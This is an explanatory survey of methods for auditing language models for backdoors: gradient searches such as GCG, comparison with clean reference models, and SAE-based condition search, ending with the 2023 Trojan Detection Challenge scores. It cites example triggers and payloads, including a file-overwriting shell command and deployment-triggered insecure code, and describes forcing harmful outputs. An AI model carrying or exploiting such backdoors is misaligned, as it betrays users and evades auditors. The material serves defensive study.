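# Finding backdoor triggers in language models: searching from a known target output or against a clean reference model

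## Backdoors, triggers and what an auditor knows

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that training has tied to a secret input, called the trigger. The output that the model has learned to produce when the trigger is present is the target output, or payload. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Competitions on the subject usually call the backdoor a "trojan". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can upload a tampered model to a public repository or plant poisoned text on the web where a developer will collect it for training, and how a developer can include poisoned data by accident. An auditor who receives a model from someone else wants to know whether it contains a backdoor and, if so, which input triggers it.

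### A small example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains small open models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in the question, and the model learns to ignore it. In the poisoned version, an eighth of the training examples open with a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:", and the answers in those examples endorse whatever the user suggested. After training, a user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito gets Lima without the prefix and Quito with it. The model follows wrong suggestions almost every time when the prefix is present. On other prompts its accuracy is about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor, so the owner has no reason to notice.

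Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model formally, using p(y | x) for the probability that a model produces output y from input x. A backdoored model follows the distribution p_t(y | x) when x contains the trigger T, and its baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise.

The payload in the Peru example is a rule, so the wording of the output changes with the question. In other backdoors, the payload is a fixed string. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, planted 1,000 triggers in one model. One of them was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", which made the model output a Unix command that overwrites a system file. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, point out that this becomes dangerous when someone runs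 the model's completions automatically in a terminal.

Triggers vary as much as payloads do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists rare strings, topics, and references to events after the model's training cutoff. When the trigger is a topic, no single string is the right answer, so the auditor has to describe the condition that activates the backdoor.

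### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit z(t), for every token t in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into next-token probabilities:

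p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. An auditor who knows the payload can therefore score any candidate input by how probable it makes that payload.

The auditor cannot try every candidate, because that vocabulary allows about 5.8 × 10^18 strings of four tokens and the trigger's length is unknown. Many searches therefore use gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each number that feeds into a calculation would change the result. If the result is the log-probability of the payload, the auditor can use the gradient to guess which tokens in the candidate are worth replacing. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a gradient-based search algorithm that swaps one token at a time.

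### The suspect, the reference and the siblings

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. The suspect model is the one under audit. A reference model is one that the auditor trusts not to contain the backdoor, and in most studies it is the suspect's base model. This choice is convenient because the base model is often public and has the same architecture as the suspect, so an auditor can directly compare the two models' outputs, internal activations or weights.

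A sibling model is another fine-tune of the same base, and it may have a backdoor of its own. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes five such models from a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security. All five are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and each has its own trigger, such as "SpyL4bb". An auditor can compare siblings to learn what is peculiar to one of them, but cannot treat any of these five as clean.

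A clean reference model is unnecessary for auditing if it can do the suspect model's job. In that case, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes, one could simply use the clean model instead. A base model usually cannot do that job, because the suspect model was fine-tuned to gain a skill the base model lacked, and the auditor's client still wants that skill.

### Two questions about any method

Methods for finding triggers differ in whether they require a known target output and whether they use a clean reference model. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

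The organisers of the 2023 challenge supplied every payload. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one track, used GCG to adjust an input until the suspect model produced a given payload. This is target-specified inversion, and it needs no second model.

A divergence search looks for inputs on which the suspect and a clean reference model give very different outputs, so it needs no known target output. In one version, Bhasin and colleagues feed the same start-of-sequence token to the suspect and a clean "guide" model, compare the next-token probabilities, and keep the tokens on which the two models differ most. The suspect then continues the text from each of those tokens, and a long run of near-certain tokens marks the continuation as a possible trigger and payload. A related method, Diff Mining, compares the two models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raises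 most often. It tends to point to the payload rather than the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and uses neither a known target output nor a clean reference model. The auditor prompts the suspect model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, and tests fragments that recur in them as candidate triggers.

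The remaining option is to use a known target and a reference model together, for instance by looking for inputs that make the payload likely in the suspect model and unlikely in the reference. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) lists the difference between the original and fine-tuned models among potential ways to isolate the real triggers, but reports no result for it.

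| | Consults the suspect alone | Consults a reference as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs the target output** | GCG search in the 2023 challenge (Straznickas and colleagues) | Suggestion without a reported result (Maloyan and colleagues) |
| **Does not need the target output** | Memorisation scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Token comparison with a clean guide model (Bhasin and colleagues) |

The columns record what a method uses, which can be much less than what the auditor has. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had the weights of both the original and the poisoned model, and they had the real triggers for 20 of the 100 payloads. The winning search still scored its candidates on the poisoned model alone. Its results therefore describe one way of using the poisoned model, and they do not show how well an auditor without the original model would do.

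Some methods have requirements that the grid doesn't list. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, most earlier detectors assume access to known clean models, and often known poisoned ones, to set their thresholds. Khilar's method ranks tokens by how strongly the change in weights between the base and suspect models acts on them. It never runs the suspect model, but besides the base model it needs about five clean fine-tunes to establish which changes are normal.

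Whether an auditor is more likely to have the target output or a clean reference model depends on where the suspect model came from. Straznickas and colleagues warn that an auditor facing a competent attacker would have neither the list of bad outputs nor access to the base model. Bhasin and colleagues also say that in real life the response is not known in advance. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a public model, though, the auditor can download the base model, so a reference is usually easier to get than the exact target output. If a developer trained the model from scratch, there may be no earlier clean version, and the auditor may have at most a guess about the kind of harm the attacker wanted.

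### Detection, elicitation and recovery

A method can succeed in three ways. Detection is correctly deciding that a model is backdoored. Elicitation is finding any string that makes the model give the target output. Recovery is finding the intended trigger, the one the attacker trained into the model. Any other input that produces the target output is an unintended trigger.

The 2023 challenge scored elicitation and recovery separately. Its page on CodaLab, a competition platform, defines "REASR" as the degree to which the submitted strings elicit the target and "recall" as the degree to which they recover the original triggers. Straznickas and colleagues elicited every payload on their own system, but no entrant identified the intended triggers. The best recall was 17%, and random inputs score roughly 14 to 16% because their wording overlaps with the triggers by chance.

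A scanner can also detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger accurately. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence when they see the trigger. It detected ten of the twelve models built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the triggers it reconstructed had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the real ones, where 1 is an exact match. It detected only four of six smaller models distilled from Qwen, but its reconstructions for those were exact. In a separate test on models that write insecure code when triggered, one string the scanner found did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

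Part of the reason is that models do not learn triggers exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but a single bar was enough to set off the behaviour. Khilar writes of recovering a "trigger-equivalent" token because fine-tuning a model on one trigger plausibly makes near variants work too.

Forcing a bad output from a suspect model does not show that it has a backdoor either, because many models without one are also vulnerable. Straznickas and colleagues also used GCG in the challenge's red-teaming track, where the task was to force harmful answers out of Llama 2 models that Meta had trained for safety. Nobody had planted a trigger for entrants to find in that track, and GCG still worked.

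An auditor who recovers a candidate trigger can usually find out whether the model was poisoned with it by typing it in and watching the response. But in one of Khilar's poisoned models, further training on clean data overwrote the backdoor while leaving a trace in the weights. An auditor who tested the trigger would have seen nothing happen, even though the weight comparison still ranked it first.

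Whether an auditor needs detection, elicitation or recovery depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone choosing between downloaded models needs only detection, because they can discard a suspect model. Elicitation exposes the payload, and so the kind of damage the attacker wanted to cause. It is a poor guide to repair because it may find an unintended trigger, and training the model to ignore that trigger may leave the intended one working. Recovery lets a defender block the real trigger at the input, search past logs for its use, and trace the poisoned examples in the training data. Maloyan and colleagues call identifying the intended triggers crucial for understanding and mitigating an attack.

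### False positives in models and in strings

A model-level false positive is a clean model that a method flags as backdoored. Khilar's detector at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size reduced the count to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positives on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models a true false-positive rate as high as 20% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Even a low rate matters when screening a public hub. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about ten false alarms for each real find.

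A string-level false positive is a harmless string that a method reports as a trigger. This can happen even in a backdoored model, so a method may correctly flag the model but report the wrong string. Bhasin and colleagues found that their search for near-certain continuations also picked up benign sequences, which they attribute to training artefacts. They added a verification step that changes each candidate's capitalisation or inserts punctuation, which tends to rule out harmless sequences but not real triggers.

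Ordinary associations between words are another source of error. If the target output is a positive film review, the word "excellent" will make that output more likely in any model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* states that a search must exclude tokens with a natural link to the target.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The string affected the weights because it was common in the training data, even though it activated no backdoor in the control.

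An unintended trigger in a backdoored model produces the payload but is not the trigger the attacker planted, so finding one counts as a success at elicitation and a failure at recovery. The same kind of string in a clean model is a bigger problem, because an auditor who takes it as proof of tampering will wrongly conclude that the model is backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, has a section on "natural trojans", meaning trigger-like behaviour in language models that nobody has tampered with.

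## How a known target output is turned back into a trigger

An auditor who knows the payload can treat the search for a trigger as a minimisation problem. Let x be a candidate input and let y be the payload, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_H. The auditor wants the x with the lowest loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the payload's tokens, and all the probabilities come from the suspect model. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the payload, and it rises as the payload becomes less likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this objective to make chat models comply with harmful requests. Their y was an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is how to", followed by the request. An auditor sets y to the payload and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

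How low the loss has to fall depends on how the model picks its output. Under greedy decoding, which the 2023 challenge used, the model outputs the most probable token at each step. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point out that a payload with a probability of at least 0.5, or a loss of about 0.69 or less, is certain to appear. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability of at least 0.5, so no other token can be more probable. In their experiments, much smaller probabilities were often enough, because greedy decoding picks a token with a probability of 0.2 if every other token is less probable. They also warn that there may be outputs that no input makes the model produce greedily. When a search fails, the auditor therefore can't tell whether the optimiser was too weak or no such input exists.

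The objective contains no term for how the attacker trained the model, so the input with the lowest loss need not be the intended trigger. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG from triggers the challenge's organisers had planted. In the smaller of the two final models, GCG stayed at the planted trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the payload more likely, so a better optimiser would not have helped recover those triggers.

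### Searching over tokens

An attacker can fool an image classifier by repeatedly changing every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Text does not allow this because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token slightly. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) identify this as one of the two main reasons attacks on text lagged behind attacks on images. The other is that it is hard to measure whether a change to a text is small.

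An auditor could try every possible single-token change and keep the best. With a 20-token prompt and the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's model, that would take about 983,000 model runs to choose one change.

GCG avoids most of those runs with a technique from an earlier attack called HotFlip. A language model first turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate chosen features of a model, explains that this lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a one in the chosen token's place and zeros everywhere else. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, yields a number for every vocabulary token at every position in the prompt.

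If g(i, v) is the number for token v at position i, then replacing the current token u with v should change the loss by about g(i, v) − g(i, u). The second term is the same for every replacement at that position, so the search can rank replacements by g(i, v) alone.

These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Jones and colleagues note that such approximations get worse as the change gets larger. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model to measure their effect.

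### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens at a time. One step of their search goes as follows.

1. Run the model forwards on the current prompt and the payload to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient for every token at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model forwards on each resulting prompt to get its true loss.
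4. Keep the prompt with the lowest true loss and start again.

Suppose the gradient predicts that putting "blue" in the third position will lower the loss by 4.0 and that "seriously" will lower it by 3.5. Running the model on both prompts shows that "blue" actually raises the loss by 0.3, while "seriously" lowers it by 1.2. GCG keeps "seriously", even though the gradient ranked it second. The published algorithm takes the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current prompt, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

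An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, picks one position and uses all its evaluations there, while GCG spreads the same number of evaluations over all positions. To test how much this matters, Zou and colleagues tried to make two chat models output 100 exact harmful strings, with 500 steps for each string. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, the figures were 57% and 3%.

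Nobody had planted the strings in either model, so these figures also show auditors how often GCG can force an exact string without a backdoor.

### Four other optimisers

Maloyan and colleagues describe four methods besides GCG for searching for planted triggers. All five have the same objective but handle discrete tokens differently.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the oldest of these methods, Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT). It also uses the HotFlip estimate, but averages the loss over a batch of different texts so that a single string works in front of any of them. The search goes through the positions from left to right, keeping several of the best partial strings. One string it found, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer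 strings were more effective in the same attack, with one word reducing accuracy to 46% and ten words reducing it to 13%. Averaging is useful to an auditor because an attacker usually wants a trigger that works inside any text, so a string that forces the payload in only one context is a weaker candidate.

Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces the string with a table of probabilities that has one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary token. It feeds the model weighted blends of token vectors, which change smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent works on the table. The objective can include penalties for text that is not fluent or that strays from the meaning of an original text. The method then draws real tokens from the table, and some of the resulting strings fail even though the blends had a low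 loss.

PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), stores a continuous vector for each position in the prompt. At every step, it runs the model with the nearest real token's vector in place of each one, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. Small updates can therefore accumulate until a vector is closer to a different token. If PEZ kept only the rounded tokens after each step, small updates could be lost and the prompt could get stuck.

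GBDA and PEZ failed on every string in the test by Zou and colleagues. The test covered two chat models and one set of strings, but the result explains why later work on inversion has mostly used GCG.

Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), from Jones and colleagues, changes one token at a time and differs from AutoPrompt in two respects. It averages the gradient over several random tokens instead of taking it at the current one, which gives a better picture of distant swaps. It can also optimise the output together with the input, by maximising

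φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where o is the output, φ is a score for the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and λ sets how much weight the model's own probabilities get. If φ rewards only one exact output, ARCA does the same job as GCG. If φ rewards a harmless input with a toxic output, the auditor doesn't need to know the wording in advance.

Jones and colleagues first tested ARCA with fixed outputs on the 762-million-parameter GPT-2. They used prompts of two to eight tokens that shared no tokens with the output, because a prompt can otherwise succeed by getting the model to copy or repeat. On toxic outputs three tokens long, ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA all failed more often than they succeeded. Among outputs that at least one run of any optimiser reached, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. The prompts were much shorter than the 20 tokens that Zou and colleagues used,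 so the optimisers had fewer ways to force an output.

When the output was not fixed in advance, ARCA reliably found non-toxic prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic text, and AutoPrompt never did. Jones and colleagues had to use a crude score φ, a table of per-word toxicity scores, because the optimiser found text that fooled neural toxicity classifiers without being toxic. An auditor who replaces a known payload with a classifier for "bad output" faces the same problem.

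### Putting the weight on the token most likely to fail

The loss L(x) is the sum of the losses on the payload's tokens, so very low losses on some tokens can hide a high loss on another. But under greedy decoding, a single wrong token breaks the payload, and the model continues from the wrong text.

The mean loss can be misleading when two candidate triggers are compared on a four-token payload. The first trigger gives per-token losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, and the second gives 1.4 on all four. A loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90%, 1.4 means about 25%, and 5 means about 0.7%. The first trigger has the lower mean loss, but greedy decoding would choose its last payload token only if every other token were even less likely, which almost never happens. With the second trigger, greedy decoding chooses each payload token whenever no other token has a probability above about 25%.

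Straznickas and colleagues considered minimising the largest of the per-token losses. A hard maximum ignores progress on every other token, so they used a smooth version of it called mellowmax. For per-token losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, it is

mm(ℓ) = (1/ω) · log( (1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓᵢ) ).

The parameter ω sets how closely mellowmax follows the worst token. Mellowmax is close to the mean when ω is close to zero and close to the maximum when ω is very large. With ω = 1, mellowmax already reverses the ranking of the two candidates.

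| Losses on the four tokens | Mean | Mellowmax (ω = 1) | Probability of the worst token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 5 | 1.33 | 3.64 | 0.7% |
| 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 24.7% |

The change also affects the gradient. The mean gives each of the four tokens a quarter of the weight, while mellowmax gives about 98% to the failing token in the first candidate, so the shortlist fills with swaps that might make that token more likely.

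Straznickas and colleagues report that the new objective, mellowmax, greatly improved their optimiser. They also retuned Zou and colleagues' settings, which cut the average time to force one payload from 120 seconds to 17 on a single A100 GPU. Both changes make payloads easier to elicit, but neither brings the search closer to the intended trigger, because mellowmax still depends only on the payload's probabilities.

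### When the auditor can list the possible targets

An auditor who does not know the payload can sometimes list all the possibilities. An image classifier can give only a fixed set of answers, so a backdoor must lead to one of them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea, and gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture.

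For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose that label when applied to any input. In a clean model, these changes should be broadly similar in size. In a backdoored model, a much smaller change is enough to produce the attacker's label, so the method flags any label whose change is unusually small. On one infected traffic-sign classifier, the median size was 64.5 and the flagged label's was 16.1, a gap of 3.65 times the typical spread around the median.

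This approach doesn't require knowing the payload or having a reference model, because the other labels act as the baseline. But it has to run one full inversion per label, and the University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists the compute this takes for models with many classes as a limitation of the method.

A language model that only sorts text can be audited in the same way. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* presents such a method for models with a fixed set of answers, with film reviews that are either positive or negative as the test case. The auditor needs a small set of clean examples for each answer. The method builds up candidate triggers one token at a time, and its score for a candidate z and a target answer t has two parts:

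S(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

M(z) measures how well z flips the model's answers. The auditor inserts z into clean reviews from the other class, subtracts the probability of t from the probability of the correct answer for each review, and averages the results. M(z) ranges from 1, when the model is certain of every correct answer, to −1, when z makes the model certain of t on every review.

K(z) penalises words with a natural tie to the target, such as "magnificent" when the target is "positive". The method runs z alone through the model and compares the internal activations with those for genuine reviews of class t, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. "Magnificent" should produce activations similar to those for a positive review, so it gets a high K and a worse score than a neutral phrase such as "Tell me seriously", which should not.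 The team calls this implicit blacklisting, because nobody has to write a list of banned words. Wallace and colleagues had used a written list of sentiment words for the same purpose.

The search starts by scoring each token on its own and keeping the best 20. It then adds every allowed token to each of the 20, tries all orders, and again keeps the best 20. The team stopped at three tokens. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, this means scoring around five million candidates instead of all 27 trillion three-token strings. The search could miss a trigger whose tokens work only in combination, because if none of them has an effect on its own, they could all be dropped in the first round.

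The team fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a compact language model from Google, on different subsets of a film-review dataset. Five copies were clean, and the other five were poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously." For three of the poisoned copies, the team inserted the phrase into 0.5%, 0.8% or 1% of the negative reviews and relabelled these as positive. For the other two, they added it to 5% or 7% of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. The trigger made every poisoned copy classify at least 98% of negative reviews as positive, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 90% to 92%.

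The search ranked "seriously" among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned copies. "Tell seriously" was among the top eight pairs in the three copies whose pairs the paper lists, and came first in one. The paper lists three-token results for two copies. "Tell me seriously" came first in one and second to "Overall some treat" in the other. These candidates are far closer to the planted phrase than anything the 2023 challenge produced, but an auditor who didn't know the answer would still have had to choose among them.

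Several wrong candidates that ranked high as single tokens were positive Romanian words, such as "sănătos" (healthy), that the filters had missed. None of them appeared among the top pairs.

To detect backdoors, the team measured how often and how confidently the five best candidate triggers for each possible answer flipped the model's answers on reviews. Ten models with two possible answers each gave 20 cases, of which five were real backdoors. Those five separated cleanly from the other 15, but the team drew the separating region on a plot of these same 20 cases, without testing a fixed threshold on new models. The result therefore shows that the two groups can be told apart in this set-up, but it does not give a false-positive rate. The test also covered only one trigger phrase and one type of small model.

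Two of the method's settings complicate the claim that the penalty replaces a reference model. First, the team used the original FLAN-T5, before fine-tuning, to blacklist tokens that it already associated strongly with either answer. This removed 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens before the search began, so the experiment did use a base model. Second, the team set λ to 40, which makes a difference of 0.05 in similarity count for as much as the whole range of M. K can therefore decide the ranking unless candidates have nearly equal similarities. However, the planted fragments stayed in the top 20 over a wide range of λ in the two poisoned copies for which the paper shows this check.

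### Free text has no list

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* leaves models with unrestricted answers to future work. A chat model can output any text, and a ten-token payload over Khilar's vocabulary has about 8 × 10^46 possible values.

An auditor could feasibly test a short list of likely payloads. At 17 seconds each, the time Straznickas and colleagues reached, a thousand candidates would take under five hours. The list would help only if it contained the payload or something close to it. Where the payload is a rule, as in Khilar's capital-city models, the auditor would have to guess the rule and build a different target for each question.

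Even with the right payload on the list, Neural Cleanse's outlier test is hard to apply to language models. Unlike the labels of a traffic-sign classifier, free-text outputs are not comparable with one another, because a polite sentence is easier to force than a rare Unix command in any model. Forcing an output also does not show that it was planted, since GCG can force chosen outputs from clean chat models. An auditor could correct for this by measuring how hard each output is to force in a clean model, but that requires a reference model.

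The auditor can broaden the target from one exact output to a type of output. Wallace and colleagues wanted a string that would make GPT-2 produce racist text, so they wrote thirty racist statements by hand and searched for one string that made all of them more likely. The trigger they found made the model produce new, similar racist text. Nobody had tampered with this GPT-2, so the approach also finds weaknesses that no attacker put there.

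### Searching for a condition instead of a string

All the searches so far return strings, which are of limited use when the trigger is a topic or a situation. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an auditor who knows the bad behaviour can work out the condition that sets it off. One motivating case is a model that writes insecure code once it detects that it has been deployed. The auditor can guess the behaviour, but not which cues the model uses to detect deployment.

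Qin and colleagues searched the model's internal activations instead of its input tokens. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the auditor adds to the activations at one layer while the model processes a prompt. Adding it can change what the model writes, much as changing the prompt would. The auditor collects harmless prompts and looks for a vector that makes the model give the known bad response to them. Because the vector is not readable in itself, Qin and colleagues compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, each with a short description of the text that activates it. If the vector is similar to a feature for fruit, the trigger probably has to do with fruit.

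They compared three ways of using the known response. The simplest, SAE-Attribution, computes the gradient of the response's loss with respect to the activations, averages it over the harmless prompts, and lists the SAE features that match it best, without training a vector. The second trains a steering vector to make the response likely while keeping the vector short. The third does the same with a combination of SAE features, adding a penalty that keeps the number of features small so that the result is easier to read.

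They tested these on three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each with a planted condition and a fixed response. The first refuses with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when the prompt concerns fruit. The second gives its fixed response only when the prompt involves both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when the prompt mentions astrology and uses prophetic-sounding language. The models gave the planted response to 91–96% of prompts that met the condition and to at most 1% of the others.

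The supervised methods recovered the condition in all three models. On the fruit model, the top two features from SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and harvests, even when the auditor supplied only the words "I won't answer". On the model with two conditions, SAE-Attribution first identified snow, and the auditor had to repeat the search on prompts about snow to find fruit. The third method found both conditions at once, in the top three features of its first vector.

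The astrology model was a blind test, since Hua built it and Qin knew only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search gave Qin a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts with different combinations of these themes, saw which ones triggered the response, and concluded that the trigger was astrology together with divination-style language.

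Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easier because each model's response was a fixed string related to the condition. "Pseudoscience", for example, suggests astrology even to someone without access to the model. They also trained the backdoors into only the second half of the model, so that an SAE made for the original Llama would still describe the earlier layers correctly. An attacker has no reason to limit a backdoor to those layers.

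The methods largely failed in more realistic settings. In one, a model had learned from invented documents the false fact that people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas safely. Given the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the auditor should have found peanuts. SAE-Attribution returned features about dietary restrictions, gluten and thunderstorms. The four trained steering vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none had a recognisable link to peanuts. Qin and colleagues also tested an unmodified Llama, looking for the concept behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons. SAE-Attribution found a feature related to Mars at only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features. The trained vectors made the model name the two moons but had no apparent link to Mars.

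Many vectors can force a given response, and an optimiser stops at any one that works, which may not be the one the real condition produces. GCG has the same problem with strings. Restricting the search to a few SAE features helped in the planted models but was not enough in the others. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic behaviour may be harder to trace back, or that the fixed response may be a poor target because the model would have phrased it differently. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

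Some versions of the search ignored the known response and looked instead for vectors with large effects on later layers. These versions failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, and were dropped early. In this setting, the search recovered the condition only when it used the known response.

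## The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge: target outputs elicited, triggers not found

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants the payloads, which target-specified inversion needs, but kept most of the planted triggers secret until the contest was over. This let them measure how often entrants got the model to produce a payload and how close they came to the planted trigger.

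### The models and the rules

The organisers fine-tuned two open language models from the Pythia family, one with 1.4 billion parameters for the base subtrack and one with 6.9 billion for the large subtrack. Each model had 1,000 trojans, with ten unrelated triggers for each of 100 target strings. The organisers revealed the triggers for 20 targets, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80.

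According to the Trojan Detection Challenge page on CodaLab, entrants submitted 20 guesses for each target, and each guess had to be between 5 and 50 tokens long. They could develop their methods on one model from 26 July 2023, with five submissions a day. On 1 November they received a new model and had a week and five submissions in total to attack it. This low limit made it hard to use leaderboard scores to improve guesses.

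The organisers also limited compute. Mantas Mazeika, one of them, told entrants they could use two days on an A100 GPU for the base subtrack and four for the large one. The organisers had made these limits much lower than the original ones so that better algorithms would count for more. Twenty guesses for each of 80 targets makes 1,600 strings, so an entrant in the base subtrack had about 108 seconds of GPU time per string.

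Straznickas and colleagues, who won the base subtrack and came second in the large one, report that the organisers used a form of adversarial training to stop standard optimisers such as PEZ and GCG from finding triggers easily. Adversarial training means training a model to resist the kind of attack it will face.

### How the organisers scored a guess

Let Yᵢ be the planted triggers for target i and Xᵢ the entrant's guesses. Recall for that target is

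Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every planted trigger y in Yᵢ and the maximum over every guess x in Xᵢ. Each planted trigger is matched with the guess closest to it, and the overall recall is the average over all targets.

BLEU is a measure of shared wording that translation researchers use to compare a machine's output with a human's:

BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ )

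Here pₙ is the share of the guess's n-word sequences that also occur in the trigger, for n from 1 to 4, and the weights wₙ are usually equal. BP, a penalty for short guesses, equals 1 if the guess is longer than the trigger and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the guess and r is the length of the trigger.

The planted trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" and an invented guess, "Putting a chunk of my savings into a new house", both have ten words, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1.

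| Sequence length | Sequences in the guess | Found in the trigger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 words | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 words | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 words | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these shares, about 0.28. Suppose the target had only one other planted trigger, and no guess shared a four-word sequence with it. That trigger's best score would be zero, and recall would be (0.28 + 0) / 2 = 0.14. The entrant would get 14% recall for using the phrase "a chunk of my", without finding either trigger.

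The second metric, REASR, measures elicitation:

REASR = (1/N) Σ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

Gᵢ is the model's greedy-decoded output for a guessed trigger, cut to the length of the target string Tᵢ, and N is the number of cases. The organisers first planned to count only exact matches, but Mazeika announced the change to BLEU when the development phase opened. Because BLEU gives partial credit, an entrant could get a REASR of 0.07 from fragments that overlap with the targets, without forcing 7% of the payloads.

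The organisers ranked entrants by the average of recall and REASR, and used recall to break ties. An entrant who elicited every target output but knew only the triggers' general style would score about 57%.

### The scores

Maloyan and colleagues compared six searches on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. PEZ, GBDA and UAT were the baselines, and the GCG and ARCA rows use code published by those methods' inventors. The last row of the table below is Maloyan and colleagues' estimate for submitting sentences that resemble the revealed triggers, without running a search.

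| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences, no search | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |

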